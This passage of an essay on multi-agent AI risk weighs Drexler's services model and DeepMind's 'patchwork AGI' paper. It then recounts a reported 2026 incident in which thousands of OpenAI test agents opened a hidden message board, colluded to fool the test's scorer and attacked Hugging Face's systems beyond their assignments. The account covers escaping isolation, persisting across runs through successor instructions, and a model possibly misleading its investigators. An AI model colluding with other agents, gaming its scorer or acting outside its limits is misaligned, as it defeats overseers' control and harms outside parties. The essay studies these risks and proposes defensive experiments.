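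A group of moderation bots on a social network illustrates how new goals could arise. Each bot tries only to increase engagement or to remove posts that users dislike, but together they might steadily push users towards certain political views. An observer could predict the network's behaviour better by treating that political effect as a goal, although no individual bot has that goal.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* presents all this as quite speculative. In February 2025 its authors knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of collective agency that posed an obvious risk. Their only examples were simpler systems, such as a swarm of small construction robots that builds structures without central control.

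Later that year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned Drexler's idea into a warning. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they suggest that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not general by themselves. For example, one agent could produce a financial report by having a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. The first agent would then combine the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. They expect cost to encourage such arrangements, because most jobs don't justify the price of the most capable model. Common standards for communication also make it easier for agents to find and use one another.

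Drexler hoped that general ability would come from a pool of services. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it could arrive without any developer in charge of it, and that people might not recognise it at first. It could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better system for assigning work. People might even be part of the patchwork of agents, doing small specialised jobs while the agents set the objectives. To detect the change, the researchers propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

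One advantage Tomašev and colleagues see in AI groups is that copies of the same model can coordinate well, because their aims are less likely to conflict. This is awkward for Drexler because the similarity would also help the copies act together against a client. Tomašev and colleagues recommend four layers of protection, starting with the design of the market in which agents deal with one another. That design includes insulation, which would keep the market away from the open internet and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. Seven months after they published the paper, a large group of agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them apart.

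### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

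The trouble started with tasks that were impossible by mistake. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software library they all used. On 8 July one agent set up a message board there. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and by 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

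The agents' main shared aim was to fool the program that scored the test. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that came directly or indirectly from the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming, vetoing and stopping work, although these sometimes broke down into conflict. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time.

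The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents seem to have been looking more for information about how the scoring worked than for answers to their tasks. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignments, but they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help one another. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scoring program didn't include the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

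This is a strong candidate for the kind of case that nobody could point to in February 2025. The aim of fooling the scorer is a much better predictor of what hundreds of agents did than their separate assignments are. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which looks like a group goal overriding individual ones, though the sacrifice was often small. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left, and one agent was told in a message that it had no score to lose. Nearly all the agents already wanted to pass the test, so they were pursuing a shared goal, unlike termites, none of which has the goal of building a mound.

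The project also continued beyond the limits on individual agents. Every agent's run ended, and technical resets could erase an agent's recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. The coordinator was the designated successor to the agent that had started the board. A series of limited runs can therefore sustain a longer project if each agent leaves instructions for the next. The limits still had some effect, since activity fell sharply after many runs ended together early on 12 July.

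### How alike the agents were

Drexler expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and don't need everyone's cooperation. The agents fit this description closely, except that there were many of them. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all taking the same test, many had the same problem, and some with identical tasks formed teams. The message board gave them a shared record of their work. METR's report describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the attack continued without it.

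The large number of agents probably made collusion easier in this case, because more agents could do more work and those that arrived late found a plan already under way. Drexler argues that large numbers make collusion harder. His argument applies when a deception needs every member to cooperate, but large numbers offer little protection when a few hundred willing members are enough.

The incident doesn't refute Drexler's case for diverse services, because OpenAI hadn't built what he recommends. None of the agents had the job of exposing the others, and few differed much in training or aims. But the incident does show that a large population of agents isn't a safeguard by itself. It also casts doubt on Drexler's assumption, at the start of his argument about collusion, that developers can control what information each system receives. OpenAI had tried to do that, but the agents found a channel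 in ordinary software.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack suggests that using a second model is not enough to prevent cooperation, but both models came from OpenAI. The 5% figure can't show whether Sol was less willing to join, because it also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI had launched. Training may matter more than the choice of model. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board.

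METR's account of the agents' motives and teamwork may not be fully reliable. The records were so long that its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model may have made the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from the text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

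Smaller mishaps came first, as Drexler expected. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Developers had a chance to learn from those episodes before the attack, but it still happened.

Developers could directly test Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile by giving two groups of agents the same impossible tasks and the same hidden channel, in a simulation with no real targets. One group would be copies of a single model. The other would mix systems with different training and include some that earned rewards for reporting cheating. If the mixed group attacked just as readily, that would be strong evidence against his claim. If one informer was enough to stop the attacks, developers would have a good reason to pay for the extra diversity.
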